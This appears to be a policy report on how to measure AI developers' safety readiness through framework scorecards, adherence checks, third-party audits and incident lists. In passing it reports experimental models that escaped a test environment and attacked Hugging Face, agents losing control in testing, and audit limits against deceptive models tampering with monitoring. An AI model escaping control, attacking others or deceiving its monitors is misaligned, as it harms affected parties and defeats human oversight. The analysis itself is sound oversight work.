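SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores do not cover the current automated research threshold, but readers can apply the same criteria to it. One criterion is whether a threshold is quantitative. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on that criterion because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI earned credit for defining one of its thresholds as a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's current figures, a doubling of progress and a factor of five, are about as specific and probably deserve similar credit.

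The clarity criterion in the 2024 rubric concerns whether two people could interpret the same commitment differently. Anthropic's commitment to outside review could be read in two ways. In its summary table, Risk Reports for this threshold are subject to review by at least one outside party, while the detailed rules require that review only if the public version is heavily redacted. According to a footnote, the table is just an overview, so the narrower rule presumably applies, but someone who read only the table would expect more scrutiny than Anthropic has promised.

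The passage would do worst on SaferAI's criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short. Version 2.2 scored 50% for a commitment to pause the training of more capable models. The current version has no such unconditional commitment, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse the change. The change may even have improved Anthropic's grade for feasibility, since a weaker commitment is easier to keep. An overall grade for the passage would hide the fact that its threshold is fairly precise but the consequence of reaching it is weak.

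### Why graders disagree

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard counts. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing in detail how a catastrophe might unfold, and ignored anything outside the frameworks, such as safety research. AI Lab Watch looked at companies' safety practices more broadly. Which ranking to use depends on whether the question is what a company has promised or how safely it behaves overall.

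Graders can also read the same framework differently. METR does not include xAI among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave xAI 50% on its halting criterion, the joint highest score. SaferAI based this on xAI's statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are serious enough. Whether that counts as a condition for halting development depends on how firm a commitment has to be, and on whether shutting down a system is the same as stopping its development.

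The same sentence can count both for and against a company. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its safety measures "may be updated if deemed necessary" after monitoring. Stelling and colleagues quote this line as an example of the discretionary language that lowers the company's scores, but also as the reason for giving it 75%, the highest score of the twelve, on checking whether safeguards still work. The two judgements are compatible, because the line mentions monitoring but leaves the company free to do nothing. Still, they show how much a score depends on which criterion the grader is applying.

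The graders agree more about the frameworks' faults. SaferAI, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute all found thresholds that were too vague or lacked numbers.

### What a good grade is worth

The main advantage of this indicator is that it takes little work. Four SaferAI researchers could cover every published framework by reading a little over 100 pages, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. Comparing frameworks also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a commitment as impractical when a competitor has already made it. Naver, a South Korean company that scored only 10% overall, commits to testing its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing. Once a commitment is in writing, employees, journalists and regulators can hold the company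 to it.

Companies choose their own risk thresholds, and they scored close to zero on seeking outside advice about how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Graders who work only from documents also reward good documentation. Amazon scored highest on protecting models against theft, at 74%, largely because it provided nearly three pages of detail, including the names of its encryption standards. That detail is better evidence than xAI's statement that its security is "appropriate", but it does not show that Amazon's models are harder to steal. A company with strong security would score worse than a less secure one that wrote a longer framework.

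Detailed promises can also create legal liability. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, so companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague even though graders mark them down for vagueness.

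## Checking whether developers keep their promises

A company can publish a detailed safety framework and then ignore it. Measuring adherence requires comparing what the company promised with what it did, and the result depends partly on choices the scorer makes beforehand.

The scorer first has to break each promise into checks with yes-or-no answers. In 2023, for example, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. One check is whether a company pays rewards for such reports. Another is whether the rewards cover its AI systems as well as its ordinary software.

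Scorers also have to specify which version of the promise they are scoring, and its date. The companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any then available. When more companies signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that always lagged behind its competitors would never have built a model covered by the July text, but the September text would have covered each of its new flagship models.

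A
 developer's score also depends on which evidence the scorer accepts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* recounts a newspaper report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A scorer who accepts only company documents would record that OpenAI tested the model but miss both of these claims.

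Finally, the scorer needs a rule for cases where a company has disclosed nothing about a promise. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it and seen no reason to publish the details.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest published attempt at this kind of scoring, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They assessed all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments, which include testing models by attacking them, protecting model weights, watermarking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on capabilities and risks. They turned the commitments into 30 checks, using the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every check, and the whole team discussed any scores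 the two disagreed on.

| Company | Checks passed (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was 52%. Every company passed the check on reporting what its models can do, and these reports also serve as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the check on sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company passed the check on helping citizens understand AI.

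Small differences in the table mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, about a quarter, and each decision changes a developer's score by 3.3 percentage points. One different judgement would put Anthropic level with OpenAI. Apple is 21 checks behind OpenAI, a gap that is much harder to explain by the scorers' judgement.

Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. The companies committed to "protecting children", for instance, without specifying how. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company did contradictory things elsewhere, so Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise about rewards for reporting flaws was also easy to satisfy. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for AI Lab Watch,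 told Transformer in 2024 that a scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero on a check if the researchers found no public document showing that it had kept the promise. This rule matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each passing two of the three security checks.

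The average of 17% corresponds to eight passes out of 48. If companies had kept half of the other 40 promises without proving it in public, the true rate would be 28 out of 48, or 58%. Outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence which rate is closer to the truth. Companies have a good reason not to publish details of their security, since these could help a thief, and they had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. The 17% is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the companies' security than that the security is bad.

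Wang and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that the companies made these promises publicly and can raise their own scores by publishing more. At least one company passed each security check, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Leaving out undocumented promises would also have produced absurd results. Apple passed four checks, so if the other 26 had been dropped for lack of evidence, it would have scored 100%. A scorer can avoid both problems by separately counting the promises a company has demonstrably kept, those it has demonstrably broken and those whose status is unknown.

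Companies without audio or image models automatically passed on watermarking because the promise did not apply to them. This partly explains the average score of 92%. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%. But companies that mostly did not develop their own models could still get zero for failing to document how they protected model weights.

The evidence is almost two years old, and companies have published much more since. Most safety frameworks now cover weight security, for example. A repeat of the study would probably give higher scores for security even if no company had made its models harder to steal. Anyone comparing the two results would have to work out how much of the increase came from better security rather than more published documents.

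### Disputed releases

Safety frameworks tend to be more specific than the White House commitments, so alleged breaches of them are easier to investigate. The best-documented disputes of 2026 involve OpenAI. This does not show that its competitors behave better, because a company with vaguer promises gives watchdogs less to check.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety, it was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

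OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's argument that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

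OpenAI kept its promise only if its reading, rather than the Midas Project's, is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company has no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy. It treated the model as having reached the High threshold in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had, but went ahead as though the model lacked autonomy, although it had no definitive evidence about that either.

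A scorer who had decided before the release which text to score against could not use a clarification that came with the model. OpenAI itself calls the earlier text ambiguous, so the fairest verdict is probably "disputed". The company still deserves some criticism for leaving the rule unclear until it had a model the rule might apply to.

The Midas Project's next complaint, in September 2026, is easier to check. That May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices met new legal requirements. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the document commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But the reports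 on OpenAI's next three releases (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra) did not mention the tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the new models under that framework. However, the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it cannot replace the missing tier in that category. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but on the public evidence this looks like a broken promise.

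The most serious dispute is about unreleased experimental OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have met the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. OpenAI later classed Astra as Critical, but outsiders could not examine the experimental models to find out whether OpenAI should have applied the rule sooner.

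Timing is also a problem with models that companies use internally. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is in broad use at the company. A company that evaluated its model too late to prevent harm would still pass a check on whether it had tested the model. The check therefore needs a deadline, such as the day the model becomes available to most staff.

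### When the promise changes

Suppose a company makes ten promises and keeps seven, for a score of 70%. If it deletes the three it broke, its score rises to 100%, although its conduct is the same. It could also leave the broken promises on its list and add ten easy ones. If it kept all ten, its score would rise to 17 out of 20, or 85%.

Companies have already weakened some of their most important promises. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

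Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a firm commitment to pause training, but version 3.0 weakened it. Some of the company's commitments now depend on what competitors do, and in other cases it promises only to "strongly consider pausing". Outsiders can check whether a company paused but not how strongly it considered pausing, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken the new promise.

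The case for such conditions is that a company that stops alone may achieve little, because its competitors can carry on and some of them may be less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the US and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. It adds that the proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

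A company that can rewrite its rule as the danger approaches has much less reason to prepare its protections early. A scorer should therefore treat the change to a conditional promise as a loss of readiness, even if the company had good reasons for it and broke no promise by making it. The conditional promise may still be more honest if the company was never going to pause alone.

To measure this, scorers need to keep old versions of every framework, judge each action by the text in force at the time, and list withdrawn promises separately. The company in the example would then have seven promises kept, three broken and three withdrawn, instead of a perfect record. The date of a withdrawal also matters, because dropping a promise years before it could apply is less suspicious than dropping it just before a model reaches the relevant threshold.

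Adherence scores can miss good conduct as well. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, after it had given up its unconditional pledge. That pledge was about training, so pausing releases would not have fulfilled it. The pause was still a costly safety measure, but a count of promises kept might leave it out.

### Promises with legal force

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, came into force in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices, its internal governance and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the company must review the framework every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It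 also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

Companies largely decide what to promise. Johnston told Forlini that the only requirement is that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, so even three violations would cost a company of OpenAI's size little. The law makes it riskier to break a promise but leaves companies free to make weaker ones. A rising adherence score after 2026 could therefore mean that companies had become more careful about what they promised.

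California has also used laws other than SB 53 to take action against OpenAI. In late September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of its investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports. The front page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 did not cover the attack, a gap that state senator Scott Wiener calls a mistake in Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California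 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

California alleges in its complaint, but has not yet proven, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

The case shows that legal powers can produce evidence that isn't in a developer's safety framework, though they may be hard to use. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even a state government has struggled to find out whether the company followed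 its own rules.

Most promises will never lead to a lawsuit. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so officials must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions but doesn't verify that they comply. A year without fines would therefore be weak evidence that every company had kept its promises.

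*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Both views can be right, since the state may have the power to check but no routine yet for doing so. The report argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, and better information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, although another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services.

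That office is one place where verification could start. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 requires large developers to send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials could compare these assessments with the companies' published frameworks and might notice a missed evaluation that the public could not see. Outside audits could also supply evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues also say that one of the main choices facing California is how detailed frameworks should be. More detail would make verification much easier. An official can quickly check whether OpenAI gave a model a risk tier, but would have to argue with the company about whether its testing was "appropriate". The state could require companies to specify who will do what, by when, and what record they will keep, without choosing the safety measures for them.

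Other governments have imposed similar duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the same requirement recurs in rules across US states and abroad: developers must implement a safety framework and update it regularly. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one such law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such oversight. The European equivalent is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act.

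One document can serve several of these regimes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the EU code, so regulators in both California and the EU could question the missing risk tiers. A scorer who counted each regulator's finding separately would count one broken promise twice.

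## Measuring third-party auditing

Outsiders cannot tell from public documents whether a company guards its model weights as well as it promised, but someone with access to its staff and records could find out. Such checks are hard to count because people use the word "audit" for at least three different activities.

One form of third-party auditing is testing a model, for instance by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. Another is reviewing a company's own tests to see whether its conclusions follow from the results. An audit of the organisation goes further and examines how the company makes decisions, protects its computers and responds to unwelcome findings.

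Brundage and colleagues define an audit as requiring deep access to non-public information, and they wrote that no such auditing existed yet at the end of 2025. But they also counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. The number of AI audits by then was therefore zero or very small, depending on whether the lowest level counts.

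The third-party auditing that existed was mostly testing. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few got early access to a model or confidential information about it. Companies' reports often left out the testers' methods and sometimes their names. Evaluators paid little attention to how companies governed risk or whether they had a good safety culture.

### What a test of one model can miss

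Brundage and colleagues describe four ways that an accurate, favourable test result can still give the wrong impression of a company. The company may have riskier models than the one it submitted, such as internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter or connect the model to new software after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. And defending the public product well does little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly defended training system.

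Publishing more would help only up to a point, because much of the relevant information is confidential. Even published test results seldom include the exact test conditions. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important, partly because companies may use some dangerous models only internally. Companies already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use AI to build a biological or chemical weapon.

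Several contributors to the paper work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. But readers can accept the main argument without trusting these contributors, because nobody can check from a public report alone whether the report is complete.

### Six questions about an audit

"Was it audited?" becomes a useful measurement only with some further questions.

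| Question | Weaker answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The company | A body independent of the company |
| What could the auditor examine? | Only what customers can use | Model internals, records and staff |
| When did the work start? | After release | Before release, or before the company's own staff used the model |
| How long did the auditor have? | A few weeks | Months, or continuous access |
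| Who decided what to publish? | The company | The auditor, apart from necessary redactions |
| What followed from a bad result? | Nothing | The company had to fix the problem or hold the model back |

Access is the most technical of these. With "black-box" access, testers send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. Testers may also need a version without safeguards. Otherwise they learn how well the safeguards work against their own attempts, but not how much damage the model could do if someone else got past them.

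The question about timing has to cover internal use because a model can do harm before its release. A rule requiring testing only before release would not have applied to the experimental OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

According to Brundage and colleagues, government institutes in the UK and US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. But a company may also be free to ignore a bad result. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework is strong on timing, because companies would have to submit models for government evaluation before release. However, the evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a deadline, the company could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would probably miss more deadlines, which would weaken the requirement.

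The answers for Anthropic's current policy are also mixed. When the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewer has good access to the report, but the review may come too late to affect the decision. The reviewer also assesses Anthropic's own analysis rather than auditing the company. A scorer who recorded only that the policy provides for outside scrutiny would leave out these details.

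### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine several of these questions into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs are their rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
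| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, decision records and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and any decision or process | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

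An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, though longer or more skilful testing might have found some. At AAL-2, auditors can repeat some of the company's own tests and catch it reporting only favourable results. They can also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined effort to deceive the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying an AI safety agreement between the US and China might require it.

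They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so anyone who counts audits at each assurance level also needs to record what the auditors found. Published findings will still tend to look good, because companies can often fix problems before the report comes out. Auditors could help readers tell whether a company was careful from the start or made hasty repairs by also reporting how many problems it fixed during the audit.

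### Counting coverage

Suppose companies release four frontier models in a year. Outsiders test three of them, two before release, and publish their own report on one. Coverage is 75% if any outside test counts, 50% if the test has to come before release and 25% if the testers have to publish their own report. A company defending the industry and a critic could therefore quote different figures and both be right. Under a stricter definition that counts only audits of the companies as organisations, coverage would be 0% if nobody had done one.

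Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by model or by company. If the three tested models come from one company and the untested one comes from its only competitor, coverage is 75% of models but 50% of companies. This could easily happen, since Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

Models that companies never release are harder to count. If one of the companies also uses a fifth model internally without any outside test, the three figures drop to 60%, 40% and 20%. But outsiders who don't know about the fifth model will still calculate 75%, 50% and 25%. Finding the right denominator would require access to the companies' records of what they have trained. This is one reason the higher assurance levels include checks on how a company has used its computing power.

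Coverage also goes out of date. If a company gives one of the three tested models a powerful new tool in the autumn and nobody tests it again, outsiders have examined only two of the four released models in their year-end form. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them are no longer true. They suggest a public tracker listing each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. But there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit, and a strict rule could make almost every audit lapse within weeks.

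Even so, a coverage percentage can show progress that the Metaculus question about unevaluated models in 2029 would not. If coverage before release rose from 50% to 90%, that question would still resolve Yes.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House later listed SpaceX in place of xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

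*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess them too. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

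The original text had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

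The last commitment is weaker than it may sound. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". The committee consists of the company's own directors, and a company that tries but fails to convene it in time has arguably met the commitment.

The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but these have not yet been fully defined, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also allows a company to hire a firm that tests models and never looks at the organisation.

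The order of the deadlines is another problem. An auditor hired on 31 December could start work a month before the company must have any standards for its controls. If the board committee meets on time, that auditor will have had about a month, enough for a quick AAL-1 audit but not for AAL-2. The first board reviews may therefore have little outside evidence unless a company hired its auditor early.

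Judged by the six questions, the accord does poorly on payment because each company hires its own auditor. None of the five dated commitments covers the auditor's access or the publication of its findings. The accord does somewhat better on consequences because the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems.

If all six companies meet the December deadline, the share of signatories with an external auditor will reach 100%, possibly before any auditor has examined anything. Hiring an auditor is only an input, so it would be more informative to report how many auditors have finished, at what level of assurance, and how many of the problems they identified have since been fixed by the companies.

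Still, the accord could make more thorough auditing easier. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some companies take part, the careful ones will bear the costs while their competitors cut corners. Having six companies hire auditors at the same time reduces that disadvantage, at least among the signatories.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering stronger forms of outside scrutiny. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who does the checking.

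FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs). MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July, which its sponsor has since revised, included some safeguards for audit quality. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new under secretary who would license and oversee the IVOs, with 180 days to write the rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

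SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government standards. Of the three bills, SAFE is the strongest on when models are tested and who employs the evaluators. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028.

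The choice between IVOs and government evaluators depends partly on speed. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece about FRONTIER's predecessor, argues for licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet and researchers will have to keep rebuilding them as AI improves. It adds that the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups that depend on the access they can negotiate. A legally backed licence could improve their bargaining position. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and spreading the work avoids giving one institution too much power.

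Khan doubts that private auditing would be quicker. There are only about five frontier developers, and the government might be able to assess them sooner than it could help create a new industry of certified auditors. Government evaluators would also be more independent of the companies. The case for using government evaluators looks strong while there are few developers, if the government can hire people who know how to test the models. It would weaken if the number of developers grew quickly.

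These bills complicate the use of a law on "third-party auditing" as an indicator. If only private auditors count, SAFE might not qualify, even though its evaluators would depend less on the companies than auditors the companies pay. A better criterion would be whether the assessor is independent of the developer, whether public or private.

### Independence, standards and secrecy

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They support a rule that the fee must not depend on the result, but such a rule is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work next year.

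Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. AI auditors would struggle to meet either limit. A firm that audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. But they warn against selling consulting to audit clients, so the other work would have to come from outside frontier AI.

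Ideally, companies would not pay their auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the deadline for the accord's signatories to hire their own auditors. In the meantime, standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. If auditors' fees and any shares they hold in AI companies were made public, scorers could at least measure how dependent the auditors are.

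Underdeveloped standards may be a bigger problem, because even a perfectly independent auditor needs criteria to audit against. Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or how far AI has begun to speed up its own development. She also objects that the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. A company with a weak framework could pass easily.

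One remedy is to have auditors judge the safeguards themselves. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that under FRONTIER's predecessor, licensed auditors would have reviewed both whether companies followed their frameworks and whether their measures against risk were adequate. Such an audit is much more useful, but it relies more on the auditor's judgement, and two competent auditors might disagree. There has been some progress on standards for the process. A group of evaluators has published AEF-1, under which auditors should disclose conflicts of interest and be free to choose their own methods. But a fair process cannot make up for tests that do not work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which limits what any auditor can certify about their behaviour.

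Qualified people are scarce too. If an AAL-2 audit took three months, a single team would need a year and a half to audit the six signatories, and by then its first findings would be out of date. Money is a smaller obstacle, since six such audits might cost little more than $6 million in total. A lead auditor could bring in outside experts on biology or computer security, so that no single firm would need to employ them all. But many of the best-qualified people hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the audited company but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise while the field is so small, although a lead auditor could end up relying on a specialist who has a stake in the result.

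Companies object that auditors might leak their secrets, and the risk is greater if one firm audits several competitors. But they already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Auditors could work on company premises or use devices that the company monitors, and the company could show each team member only part of the material. Software can also let outsiders test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried one such system by January 2026, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

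Confidentiality is therefore a poor reason to refuse an auditor access, though it is a good reason to control that access. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Anyone scoring companies could similarly record refusals separately, so that a company that turned an auditor away would not get the same mark as one that had never been audited.

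## Reading public incident lists

An audit can find a weak safeguard before it fails, while an incident list records what happened after a failure. Incident lists provide two indicators of readiness that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a good public list exists, and the second is the number of incidents on it, which is meant to show how often AI causes harm. A country with no list would have no recorded incidents, even if AI often caused harm there.

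The case for keeping an incident list holds even if the count is high. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, expect reporting to make people more aware of the risks, give developers a reason to be careful, and help governments write rules for failures that really happen. If reporting works, the list should grow at first, as people get used to reporting failures they used to keep quiet about.

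### Three lists

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by deployed AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether to accept it. According to the AIID, their decision depends mostly on whether someone alleges that the event meets the criteria, so an entry does not mean the editors have established what happened. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, severity and extent of the harm is unavoidable.

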